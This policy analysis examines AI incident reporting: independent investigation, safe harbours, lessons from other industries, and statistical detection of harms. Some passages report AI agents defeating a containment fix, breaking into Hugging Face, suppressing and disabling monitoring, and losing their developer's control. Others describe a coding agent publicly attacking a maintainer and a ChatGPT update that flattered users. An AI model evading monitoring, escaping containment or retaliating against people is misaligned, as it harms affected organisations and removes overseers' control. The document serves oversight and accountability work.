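According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company engaged outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings and suggest improvements. But OpenAI chose these advisers, and it agreed the terms with METR and Redwood. It could remove non-public information from METR and Redwood's report, and it limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. A reader on the web forum LessWrong, commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents'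 behavior, reasoning*, called these terms extremely restrictive and asked for the kind of access the NTSB has.

Wijk and colleagues knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They say this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Investigators with a legal right of entry would not face this pressure, because they would not need an invitation.

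The shortage of experts is the most serious objection. Ezell and colleagues note that regulators may lack the technical knowledge to investigate thoroughly, and many of the people who have it work for the companies under investigation. The NTSB partly addresses this problem by letting manufacturers and airlines contribute engineers while the board stays in charge. The number of investigations would also have to stay small. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. METR suggests that companies log all incidents and reserve deeper investigation for the worst.

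Trade secrets are easier to handle. OpenAI removed some details of how it had trained the research model, but Wijk and colleagues wrote that, except where they noted otherwise, those details were not important to their conclusions. An inquiry into the training itself would involve far more sensitive material. The investigator could give the agency a full report and the public a shorter one, as long as the investigator rather than the company decides what to leave out.

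A new body could also add another inquiry. By late August, Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena and other states had made requests, according to Axios. The EU AI Office also opened an investigation. These offices apply different laws, but they all need to know what the agents did. If one investigator established the facts and shared them, OpenAI's engineers would not have to explain the same logs to each office while still repairing the damage. States and the EU could still ask further questions, so some duplication would remain.

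The case for an independent investigator is strong when an agent has seriously affected another organisation, or when a developer has lost control of a model and cannot explain why. Governments would not necessarily need a large new agency for this. Much of what was missing in August was authority rather than skill. METR and Redwood had capable people, and they published within a month of reaching their agreement with OpenAI. A law could let a regulator appoint such a group, set its questions and require the company to hand over the records. A small permanent staff could manage the appointments and keep the findings. The NTSB often takes a year or more to investigate a major accident. That would be too slow for models that companies replace within months, so the investigators should also publish early findings.

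### Following up the repair

GovAI would require developers to plan how they will fix a failure, have someone check that they have done so, and make sure the rest of the industry learns from it. In early July, OpenAI's agents got round the company's first repair within days. The federal guidance advises companies to verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume work, but leaves the verification to them.

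A final report should name each change the company made in response to the incident, the date it was made and the test that shows it works. If an AI agent escaped the system it was confined to, the company could give agents the same kind of task in a sealed copy of that system and report how many got out. The agency could ask the company to repeat the test a few months later on its current model, because a barrier that held against the old model may not hold against a more capable one.

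## How to get candid reports

A candid incident report explains what went wrong, who noticed it and what they did next. An agency needs these details to prevent the next failure, but a regulator or plaintiff can use them to show what the company knew and when. Company lawyers therefore have a reason to keep reports short and vague.

Two legal actions from autumn 2026 show the risk, although there is no evidence that a disclosure prompted either of them. In October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. Each was more than 50 pages long and requested documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News) reports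 that the inquiry opened in the summer, so Anthropic's October disclosures cannot have started it. Later in October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force that told developers in October to report incidents immediately. A careful lawyer would assume that anything a company tells the task force could reach the FTC.

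California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that the company misled and endangered the public by developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. Bonta cites OpenAI's own publications against it, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). In one, OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

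The suit also accuses OpenAI of disclosing too little. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If both figures count the same kind of event, OpenAI had disclosed at most about a third of them.

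The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that account is right, OpenAI was more open with researchers from METR and Redwood, who had no power to sue or fine it. Over the summer, it had shown them about 1,300 transcripts on agreed terms.

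Suppose a company expects $20 million in legal costs if it reports an event, and $60 million if it hides the event and is found out. Hiding it is cheaper on average if the chance of discovery is below 20/60, or one in three. California's maximum fine of $1 million for failing to report would barely change that threshold. Legal protection that cut the cost of reporting to $5 million would lower it to one in twelve. Whistleblowers and victims also help by making discovery more likely.

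### Mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), a paper from Georgetown's CSET, compares three ways to collect reports. Mandatory reporting legally requires organisations to report certain incidents. Voluntary reporting invites organisations and professionals to submit reports, usually under set guidelines. Citizen reporting is open to the public, journalists and watchdog groups.

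Mandates tend to produce far more reports. New York's mandatory system for hospitals recorded 11,028 harmful events between 1998 and 2003. Over a similar period, a national voluntary system run by the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, collected 176 from the state. The gap is probably somewhat misleading, because the voluntary system covered only death, permanent harm and severe temporary harm. But few hospitals join voluntary systems. When Dixon and Frase wrote, a federal programme for sharing patient safety data had 103 registered providers, while the US had 6,129 hospitals.

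Car crash reports show a similar pattern. The US road safety regulator investigated 42 crashes between 2016 and 2021 that probably involved driver assistance systems. In 2021 it ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance, and it recorded 522 in the next two years. Part of the increase must be because the later figure counts all reported crashes, not only those the regulator investigated, and because more such cars were on the road.

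Mandatory reporting still misses whatever the rules leave out, and companies can exploit vague wording. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim describe how the same road safety regulator was unclear about which defect documents carmakers had to hand over. Some carmakers denied that the defects existed or that they affected safety, and one later recalled cars for the fault the regulator had identified.

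Citizen reporting can catch events that no law covers, but outsiders rarely know what happened inside the company involved. The two main public databases of AI incidents rely on media reports and classify harms differently, which makes their data hard to compare.

Dixon and Frase would require companies to report a defined set of incidents, let them report others voluntarily, and give the public an easy way to report harm. Every agency would collect the same minimum information. Dixon and Frase insist on this because American states adopted different versions of a standard list of serious hospital events, so nobody can reliably add up the results.

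California and Illinois already have a weak form of this system, though companies have little reason to use its voluntary channel.

### Seven design choices

Wei and Heim compare incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe each system by seven design choices.

| Choice | Options | Experience in other industries |
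|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning from failures, or holding someone accountable | Few systems pursue both, because fear of punishment discourages reports |
| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, staff, users, victims or others; a regulator or another body | Pesticide reports come from farm workers, doctors, poison control centres and many others |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Most systems do not take both safety and rights incidents |
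| Stage of the risk | A flaw, a flaw exposed to real use, a near miss or harm | In one hospital study, 82% of reported incidents did no harm |
| Compulsion | Mandatory or voluntary | Mandates usually cover severe harm |
| Identity of the reporter | Open, confidential or anonymous | Staff fear reprisals, but anonymous reports are hard to follow up |
| What happens next | Sharing, publication, audit or enforcement | The US Coast Guard runs a single contact point that forwards reports to the right agency |

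A reporting system's goal largely determines its other design choices. An agency that wants to learn from failures should promise confidentiality and keep the reports away from anyone who issues fines, but one that wants to hold companies accountable needs mandatory reports, names and penalties. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that governments may need separate systems for the two goals.

The federal government has not kept incident learning and law enforcement separate for AI. NIST would be well suited to run a learning system because it does not regulate AI companies. But the head of a law enforcement agency co-chairs the task force that demands incident reports. Companies would have more reason to trust NIST if the law barred NIST from passing their reports to the FTC.

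### Aviation

The Aviation Safety Reporting System is the usual model for voluntary reporting. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others use it to report mistakes and hazards, including ones that harmed nobody. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, pays for the system, but NASA runs it. NASA doesn't regulate airlines, so pilots who report their mistakes to it are not confessing to the agency that licensed them.

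NASA's analysts read each report and can call the reporter with questions. They remove names and other identifying details before adding the report to a database, and they warn the FAA and the industry about serious hazards. The FAA cannot use a report to punish the person who filed it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still record the violation, but it generally waives the penalty if the mistake was unintentional and the person reported it within ten days.

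The system had received more than two million reports by 2023. Nobody knows how many events go unreported, since filing is voluntary. One study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that the FAA's reporting systems captured 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. The share is probably lower for pilots' mistakes, because pilots can be blamed for those.

A railway version of the system, also run by NASA, was much less successful. Only 23 of about 800 American railway companies had joined by 2022, and some left because they thought it was ineffective. Confidentiality alone is therefore not enough to persuade companies to take part. AI has an advantage, because a programme could cover most frontier models even if just a handful of companies joined.

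The comparison between aviation and AI is weakest on whom the reporting system protects. NASA's system mainly protects individuals who could lose a licence. AI engineers don't have such licences, but they may fear being fired or sued for revealing company secrets. Labour unions help run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes, but AI companies have almost no unions. AI developers also compete on the technical details that a useful report would contain.

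### Drugs and medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) combines mandatory and voluntary reporting. Drug manufacturers must report serious side effects, and medical device manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have contributed to. Device manufacturers must also report malfunctions that harmed nobody but would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. This rule shows that a law can require reports of some near misses without covering every small fault. Doctors and patients can report voluntarily through the FDA's MedWatch programme. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 90% of the reports in the FDA's central database are mandatory reports from device manufacturers.

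Hospitals must report deaths linked to medical devices, but a party to a private lawsuit generally cannot use a hospital's report as evidence unless the hospital knew it contained false information. Manufacturers' reports lack this protection, though filing one is not an admission that the device caused the harm. The FDA publishes many device reports after removing patients' identities.

An AI law could protect deployers in the same way. A bank might notice that its AI assistant has moved customers' money without permission, but hesitate to report it because the customers could sue. If the customers could not use the report itself in court, the bank would risk less by warning the agency. They could still use their own records to recover the money.

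Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that a median of 94% of adverse drug reactions went unreported. Manufacturers must report the cases they know of, but they don't hear of a case if the doctor doesn't connect the symptom with the drug. Harm from AI may be even harder to recognise, because people who follow a chatbot's bad advice usually have no doctor looking for the cause.

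AI also changes faster than medicines. A tablet contains the same drug from one year to the next, but a developer can update a model overnight, and each deployer gives it different tools. Two reports about the same product may therefore describe quite different systems.

### Cybersecurity

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires organisations in sectors such as energy and healthcare to report substantial cyber incidents and ransom payments to the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. The duty depends on a detailed rule from CISA, which missed Congress's October 2025 deadline for issuing it. An AI law that left its main definitions to an agency could face a similar delay.

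The act's protections are a better model for AI than its timetable. A regulator generally cannot punish a company on the basis of information obtained only through the company's report. Courts cannot admit the report as evidence, or documents the company created solely to prepare it. Plaintiffs can still obtain the logs and emails the company would have had anyway. If a company fails to report, CISA can issue a subpoena and pass the answers to regulators or prosecutors.

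Most victims of cyberattacks don't report them unless they have to. After spending months inside the network of a ransomware gang called Hive, the FBI reported in 2023 that only about 20% of Hive's victims had contacted law enforcement. Mandates can also improve companies' security. Wei and Heim cite a study which found that state laws requiring companies to report data breaches to the attorney general reduced consumer complaints about identity theft by 10.1% on average. The threat of enforcement may have led companies to protect data better, which is evidence against shielding companies from all consequences of what they report.

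The same study found that companies in states that exempted breaches of encrypted data did not report them even when the thief had also stolen the key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. Multiple mandates cause other problems. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security counted at least 45 reporting requirements across 22 federal agencies, some of them duplicates.

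Cyberattack reports differ from AI incident reports mainly because a company reporting a cyberattack is usually the victim of a crime. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face was the victim and OpenAI was responsible for the agents. Protecting a company from the consequences of an incident is harder to justify when its own system harmed others.

### The case for a safe harbour

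A safe harbour is legal protection for a party that reports in good faith and on time. GovAI recommends a pilot for early, candid reports of AI incidents. The argument has four premises:

1. Agencies need details that only the company has, soon after the event.
2. Providing those details increases the company's legal risk.
3. Companies respond to this risk by reporting less or keeping fewer records.
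4. Protection would produce better reports without making companies much less careful.

The July break-in supports the first premise, and California's use of OpenAI's publications supports the second. The evidence for the third comes mostly from other fields. In one survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from use in lawsuits. But what individual doctors expect to do may be a poor guide to what companies would do. Wei and Heim also cite research suggesting that companies keep less documentation when they fear a court will see it.

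The fourth premise is the weakest, because a safe harbour could shield negligence. If OpenAI had reported the alarm of 27 June the next day but let the test continue, it could have used that report under a broad safe harbour to avoid responsibility for the break-in two weeks later, leaving Hugging Face to pay for the damage.

Governments should protect only reports that are prompt, complete and made in good faith, and the protection should cover the report but not the conduct it describes. Under this rule, California could not quote OpenAI's report in court, but it could obtain the logs, question the staff and sue over the decision to continue. Hugging Face could still claim compensation. OpenAI would lose its protection if it had left out facts it knew.

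"Complete" needs a careful definition, since no company knows everything in the first few days. A report could fairly count as complete if it included what the company knew at the time and the company corrected it later. Companies would still face some risk, because an attorney general could use a report that a court cannot see to work out which logs to demand. The agency would need to keep the reports away from staff who bring lawsuits.

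A bigger obstacle is that if New York promised not to use a report in its own enforcement, the promise would not bind California or the EU. At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT when California filed its case. A state could test such a promise on its own fines, but only Congress could offer protection across the country.

Reports of near misses deserve stronger protection than reports of incidents that hurt someone. Wei and Heim find a consensus in the research that companies and staff should not be punished for reporting their own near misses. A near miss leaves no victim to compensate, and the report gives the agency an early warning it would probably not get otherwise.

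Kolt and colleagues also suggest liability safe harbours, as well as a bond that would not shield developers from liability. Developers would pay the bond before joining a voluntary reporting scheme and get it back in stages if they took part in good faith. The bond would have to be large to influence a frontier developer, and companies would object to paying it unless a neutral body judged their good faith.

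### Confidentiality and public disclosure

New York, like California, exempts incident reports from its public records law, so a journalist cannot get one by asking the state. This protects companies from bad publicity and competitors but gives them much less protection from lawsuits, because the exemption alone does not stop a court from ordering a company to hand over its own documents. In Illinois, developers must send their reports to the attorney general, the official who can sue them.

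Some secrecy is necessary, because attackers could copy an agent's escape route before other companies have closed it. But secrecy also keeps information from people who could use it to protect themselves, and makes it hard to tell whether the agency acted. Wei and Heim describe manufacturers that used confidential settlements and court orders to keep dangerous defects from the public.

The yearly summaries that the three state laws require are a weak compromise. They arrive long after most incidents, and removing a company's name does little to hide its identity when only a few companies build frontier models. For example, anyone who follows the news could identify a developer whose agents had attacked a model-sharing website.

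It would be better to publish each report in two stages. The agency could quickly announce which system was involved, what harm it did and what users should do. It could release the technical explanation once the developer had fixed the fault, or after a set period such as 90 days. Security researchers often follow a similar timetable for disclosing software flaws. The company's own analysis of its mistakes could stay confidential for longer, because its lawyers would most want to leave that part out.

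### Whistleblowers, users and victims

Employees are often the only people who can contradict a company's account. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) alleges that OpenAI suppressed internal safety warnings about ChatGPT. If that is true, only someone inside the company could have alerted an agency to the warnings early.

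California's SB 53 protects employees who report a serious danger only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish these employees for such reports, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel. An engineer who builds products and sees an alarming log may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct, and much dangerous behaviour by AI models breaks no law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards that critics wanted. Protection should depend on what a person reports rather than on their job, and it should include contractors, who also test models and read logs.

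The EU's AI Office opened a channel for anonymous tips in November 2025. Anonymity helps people who fear for their careers, but the office needs a way to ask them questions, because a short tip about a complex model is hard to investigate.

Users and victims see harms that employees do not, but they seldom tell the government. In a European Commission poll, 81% of consumers who had reported a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a public authority. For AI, this means most complaints will go to the company behind the app, which may not have built the model. A law could require that company to pass serious complaints on to the developer and the agency.

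Outsiders have already done much of the reporting without a formal role. GovAI notes that the public learned of recent AI incidents from independent researchers, companies that AI agents had broken into, government evaluators and the developers' own disclosures. American road safety officials use a public complaints website to detect defects, open investigations and start recalls. By contrast, the state AI laws let officials decide whether to review reports from the public.

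The states should require a review at least when a report names a victim and gives some evidence. The office could then check whether the developer had reported the same event and, if not, ask why.

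## How separate reports become a warning

A single report rarely shows whether a problem is widespread. If someone tells New York's DIGIT that a chatbot encouraged them to hurt themselves, the office can examine that conversation, but it has to compare the report with others to judge whether the product has a fault.

### Where the existing collections get their cases

Booth (2026) describes the AI Incident Database as a crowd-sourced repository of media reports. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) listed 148 new incidents for May to July 2026, up from 109 in the previous quarter. The new incidents brought the numbering up to 1618.

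The 36% increase is weak evidence that AI was becoming more harmful, because it partly reflects how the entries were found. At least 15 of the new entries, more than a third of the increase, concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of manipulated videos around its election and then searched back through the local news. The batch also includes older cases, such as an alleged wrongful arrest from 2021. Atherton warns readers not to treat clusters like the one from Kosovo as a measure of how often harm occurs.

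The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses software to find cases in the news and sorts them by categories such as industry, type of harm and people affected. By early December 2026 the OECD listed about 19,500 incidents and hazards, twelve times as many as the AI Incident Database, partly because the monitor counts warnings as hazards. In September it added an interview in which Anthropic's chief executive warned that AI agents could take over the internet. It also has two entries for the news that the heads of AI companies wanted to slow development. The total can also fall. It was 17,629 when the newest entry dated from 14 September, and 17,048 two days later.

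The AIAAIC Repository is an independent collection that takes submissions from the public. It covers controversies as well as incidents, and includes algorithms and automation in general, so its entries are hard to compare with those of the other two.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes its cases from the AI Incident Database and classifies them with a language model. The database hosts several classification schemes but, as Sidhu and colleagues note, has not applied any of them to every case. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the tracker covers 1,600 incidents and sorts them by cause, risk and severity, among other things. The project warns that voluntary reporting biases the sample and that nobody has yet systematically validated the classifications.

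The MIT AI Risk Initiative finds that about half of the incidents involve systems that generate images, voices or video. Such systems may well cause a lot of harm, but a fake video of a politician is also more likely to make the news than a wrongly rejected loan application. The share of incidents caused by a system's lack of ability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. Systems may have become more reliable, or the share may have fallen only because there were more stories about deepfakes.

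Press attention and the databases also reinforce each other. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from early 2026, when a post on the AI Incident Database's blog called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later the Guardian, drawing on the database's collection of news stories, reported that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale.

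### The proportional reporting ratio

Drug regulators have long worked with incomplete reports. They often don't know how many people took a drug, or how many had a side effect and told nobody. Their analysts therefore compare the reports with one another, a method called disproportionality analysis.

Someone has to compare the reports, and not every reporting system provides for this. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two American examples. Officials continually check the national vaccine database, VAERS, for side effects that appear unusually often with a particular vaccine. The consumer finance regulator instead passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which must respond. Academics later found troubling patterns in those complaints, but Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no enforcement action or law that resulted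 from such patterns.

A standard measure in drug safety is the proportional reporting ratio. It is the share of a product's reports that concern one harm, divided by that share for all other products:

ratio = (reports of the harm for X ÷ all reports for X) ÷ (reports of the harm for other products ÷ all reports for other products)

Suppose an agency has 600 reports about chatbot X, of which 30 concern self-harm, and 4,000 reports about all other chatbots, of which 40 concern self-harm. The shares are 5% and 1%, so the ratio is 5. A common rule of thumb in drug safety is to investigate a possible link between a drug and a side effect if the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and a statistical test suggests that the excess isn't due to chance. The self-harm reports about chatbot X would easily meet all three conditions.

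Now suppose a newspaper reports a death linked to X, and 60 more people come forward with self-harm cases, although X is no more harmful than before. The agency then has 90 self-harm reports out of 660, and the ratio rises to about 13.6. The new reports may all be true. Asking when each event happened would help the agency see whether the cases were recent or went back years.

Publicity can also hide a problem. If an outage prompts 1,400 complaints about X, the share of reports that involve self-harm falls to 30 out of 2,000, or 1.5%. The ratio drops to 1.5, below the usual threshold, although just as many people are coming to harm.

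Publicity can affect whether reports get a response. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed conspiracy theories. Users posted striking examples on Twitter, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Around the same time, people on Reddit described severe mental health crises after long conversations with ChatGPT, but their reports led to no comparable response. Dai, Raji and colleagues suggest that likes and retweets worked as a crude count of how many users shared the first problem, though they accept that the second was also harder to fix.

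The ratio is therefore a good reason to investigate a product, but it doesn't show how often the product harms people or whether it causes the harm at all. For example, people who are already in distress might prefer X to other chatbots.

### Adding exposure

To turn reports into a rate, an agency needs the exposure, the amount of use during which an incident could have occurred. Suppose people had 300 million sessions with X and 100 million with all the other chatbots. Before the newspaper story, X had 30 ÷ 300 = 0.1 self-harm reports per million sessions, while the others had 40 ÷ 100 = 0.4. X's rate was a quarter of the others', although the ratio had made X look five times worse.

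The two results are compatible because self-harm makes up a larger share of X's reports, but X's users file far fewer reports overall. They file 2 reports of any kind per million sessions, compared with 40 for the other products.

The rate measures how often people report harm, not how often harm occurs. Suppose X's users report one self-harm case in a hundred, perhaps because the app has no complaint button, while users of the other products report one in ten. The true rates are then 10 cases per million sessions for X and 4 for the others, so X is more dangerous despite its lower reported rate. Publicity also distorts the rate. The 60 extra reports triple X's rate to 0.3 per million sessions.

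An agency could survey users, or have the company check a random sample of sessions, to estimate what share of cases people report. It would also have to choose the unit of use carefully, because a session might be a single question about the weather or a three-hour conversation with a virtual companion. For agents, the number of actions they take on outside systems would probably be a better measure. Companies hold most of these figures, so a reporting law should require large developers to supply them regularly, at least for each main product.

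### Correcting press counts

Abraham and colleagues tried to make press-based counts more useful with methods from public health, where officials also work with late and patchy data. They estimate how many recent incidents have yet to reach the press, divide the counts by exposure where they can, and use Google search interest to adjust for publicity. They then assign each type of incident to one of six phases:

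1. no known cases
2. rare cases
3. rapid growth without effective countermeasures
4. a persistently high level without effective countermeasures
5. persistent harm that countermeasures have reduced
6. rare cases under effective control

The phases are meant to guide policy. For example, an agency might simply watch a rare harm but investigate one that is growing quickly.

Self-driving cars offer an unusual chance to check this approach because California requires companies testing them to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage each year. Abraham and colleagues took 75 self-driving incidents from the AI Incident Database, with 565 media reports, and compared them with the state's records from 2019 to early 2025. The correlation between the monthly figures was only 0.12, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together. Allowing for a delay of up to six months did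 not produce a significant match. The phases derived from each source agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

The two sources don't cover exactly the same events, because the state also records minor collisions that newspapers wouldn't mention. Even so, an agency that relied on the news would have learned almost nothing about when collisions were increasing. The number of press-reported incidents was roughly flat between late 2020 and late 2024, while the number per million miles driven fell. That decline was small enough to be due to chance.

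Deepfakes are harder, because nobody knows how many people make them. Abraham and colleagues used the popularity of eight open-source deepfake tools on the software site GitHub as a stand-in for exposure. Using 296 incidents from 2017 to 2025, they found a lasting rise in risk starting in March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged. The result held when they varied their statistical settings, but it depends on how well GitHub popularity tracks exposure. GitHub users "star" projects that interest them, so stars are a poor guide to how many fraudsters use a tool, and they leave out commercial websites.

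Abraham and colleagues also had to use judgement to label this rise. Their six-phase rules classed deepfakes as a persistent harm that countermeasures had reduced, but they chose "unmitigated" instead because nobody had shown that any countermeasure had lastingly lowered the risk. That seems sensible, but it means the formula did not settle whether countermeasures were working, which is what a policymaker would most want to know.

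They conclude that expert panels should decide the phase, using the statistics as one input. To show that this can work, they identified important changes in California's self-driving industry from the press reports alone, such as the arrival and departure of the company Cruise. This is weak evidence, because they had already seen the state's collision data. A fairer test would give the press reports to experts who had not seen that data.

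### Finding a group that a system harms more

A product that is safe for most people can be dangerous for a few. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to detect this from individual reports as they arrive. The analyst chooses a multiple in advance, then tests whether a group's share of reports is greater than that multiple of its share of users. If teenagers make up 10% of users and the multiple is 2, the test looks for evidence that they account for more than 20% of reports.

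Such a group may simply report harm more readily, so the analyst has to assume a limit on how much more readily it does so. If the group is at most b times as likely as the average user to report a harm, its true risk is at least β ÷ b times the average. For example, if β is 1.75 and b is 1.25, the group's risk is at least 1.4 times the average.

An ordinary significance test assumes that the analyst looks at the data once. Someone who checks after every report has many more chances to mistake a run of bad luck for a real pattern. One of the methods that Dai, Gradu and colleagues use avoids this by measuring the evidence as the winnings of an imaginary gambler, who starts with $1 and bets that the next report will come from the group. In the teenager example, a moderate bet might multiply the money by 1.4 if the next report comes from a teenager and by 0.9 if it does not. If teenagers file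 20% of reports, the money stays the same on average, because 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1. If they file more, it grows on average.

With 29 groups and a 10% limit on the risk of any false alarm, the test flags a group once its gambler has $290 (29 ÷ 0.1). The chance of ever turning $1 into $290 in a fair game is at most 1 in 290, however long the game lasts. The chance of a false alarm for at least one of the 29 groups is therefore at most 29 in 290, or 10%.

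Dai, Gradu and colleagues tried this on reports to VAERS of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. With β at 2, the test would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. Published studies confirmed the pattern only later. However, the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis. In early 2021 an official would first have needed doctors' accounts of individual cases to suggest it.

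They also simulated complaints from rejected mortgage applicants, using real data from three large American lenders, to find groups that lenders refused unusually often despite healthy finances. The researchers varied who was likely to complain, including an unhelpful case in which applicants with the worst finances complained most. On average, the first group the betting test flagged had a true risk 65% to 98% above the average, depending on the settings.

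An agency could use the same test to find out whether a chatbot is worse for children or for speakers of a particular language. But it would need to know each group's share of users, and companies often don't know their users' ages. The test also compares groups only with the average, so it would miss a fault that harms everyone equally. An organised campaign could flood the system with reports from one group, so the agency would have to check a sample of the reports.

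### False alarms, missed warnings and severity

An agency that watches many products will get many false alarms, even with a good test. Suppose it checks 1,000 combinations of product and harm, and ten of them have a real problem. If the test catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990, the agency gets about 59 alarms, and only about 15% of them are real.

Whether that is acceptable depends on what the agency does next. Suppose a missed fault would cost the public $50 million and acting in time would prevent that loss. A first check that costs $50,000 is worth making if the chance of a real fault is above 0.1%. Suspending the product for a week, at a cost of $20 million, is worthwhile only if that chance is above 40%. An alarm with a 15% chance of being real therefore justifies questioning the company but not suspending the product.

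A stricter test produces fewer false alarms but takes longer. In the mortgage simulation, when every rejected applicant complained, the betting test needed an average of 519 complaints with β at 1.2 and 9,977 with β at 1.8. Dai, Gradu and colleagues suggest starting with a low β and raising it as reports come in, which fits well with a first check that takes little work.

Triage means deciding which cases need attention first, and usually involves a severity scale. Experts use these scales inconsistently, even though they look objective. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers independently rated ten incidents for ten types of harm. Their agreement on severity was only "fair", at 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

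The same pilot tested whether AI could sort the reports. Several models matched or exceeded the human reviewers' level of agreement on severity, but four of the eight models did worse than chance at assigning the EU AI Act's risk levels. After the team clarified the instructions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human level on every scheme. However, the team had developed those instructions on the same ten incidents, and the human level was easy to match because the reviewers often disagreed. AI can probably put a large number of reports in rough order, as long as a person also reads a random sample of those it ranks lowest.

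### When one country should alert others

The World Health Organization's regulations require countries to report even a single case of the most dangerous diseases, including smallpox, SARS and new types of influenza in people. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar system for AI and tests it on ten cases.

The system is a flowchart with eight criteria. An assessor first asks whether AI contributed to the incident and whether existing rules exclude it, as they may for military uses. Three kinds of event then go straight to international coordination, even if nobody has been harmed: AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control. For everything else, the assessor combines incidents that share a root cause and rates the harm from 1 to 5. The remaining criteria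 cover spread across borders, irreversible damage, and near misses that reveal a weakness elsewhere.

The possible outcomes are to escalate, which means that countries need to coordinate, to alert others by sharing information, or to discard the case:

| Case | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-linked hackers use Claude Code for espionage in several countries | Escalate | Meets the conditions for immediate escalation |
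| Users of xAI's Grok make sexualised images of people without consent, about 6,700 an hour at the peak | Escalate | Severe once combined |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, exposes 1.5 million access tokens | Alert | Little harm so far, but a serious near miss |
| Chatbot users suffer psychological harm | Escalate | Severe once combined |
| A coding agent publicly attacks a software maintainer who rejected its work | Alert | Below the severity threshold, but a sign of wider risk |
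| Indian authorities stop an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | Nobody has confirmed that AI played a part |
| Israel's military reportedly uses AI to identify targets | Discard | Existing rules exclude military uses |
| OpenAI allegedly fails to warn police about a user who later commits a school shooting | Discard | AI could have revealed the danger but did not cause it |
| Russian military intelligence funds a campaign of AI-written fake news | Escalate | Linked incidents across borders, with lasting effects |
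| A pro-Russian network of websites plants false stories in AI training data | Escalate | Ten major chatbots repeated its claims a third of the time |

The strongest result is that a system that judged each image or conversation separately would have missed both the Grok images and the psychological harm, which each involved very large numbers of people. EU rules for banks already require firms to combine computer incidents with the same root cause. They also set measurable thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients or a disruption of more than 24 hours.

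The severity ratings are less convincing. When Gomez and colleagues applied the scale's numerical descriptions, neither case reached level 4, the threshold for "severe", in any category of harm. Both scored 3 in several categories, but the scale has no rule for adding these up. The decision to escalate therefore rested partly on judgement, and other assessors might have decided differently. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest exercises with people from different organisations. They would also rate harm as more severe if the victims were especially vulnerable, such as children.

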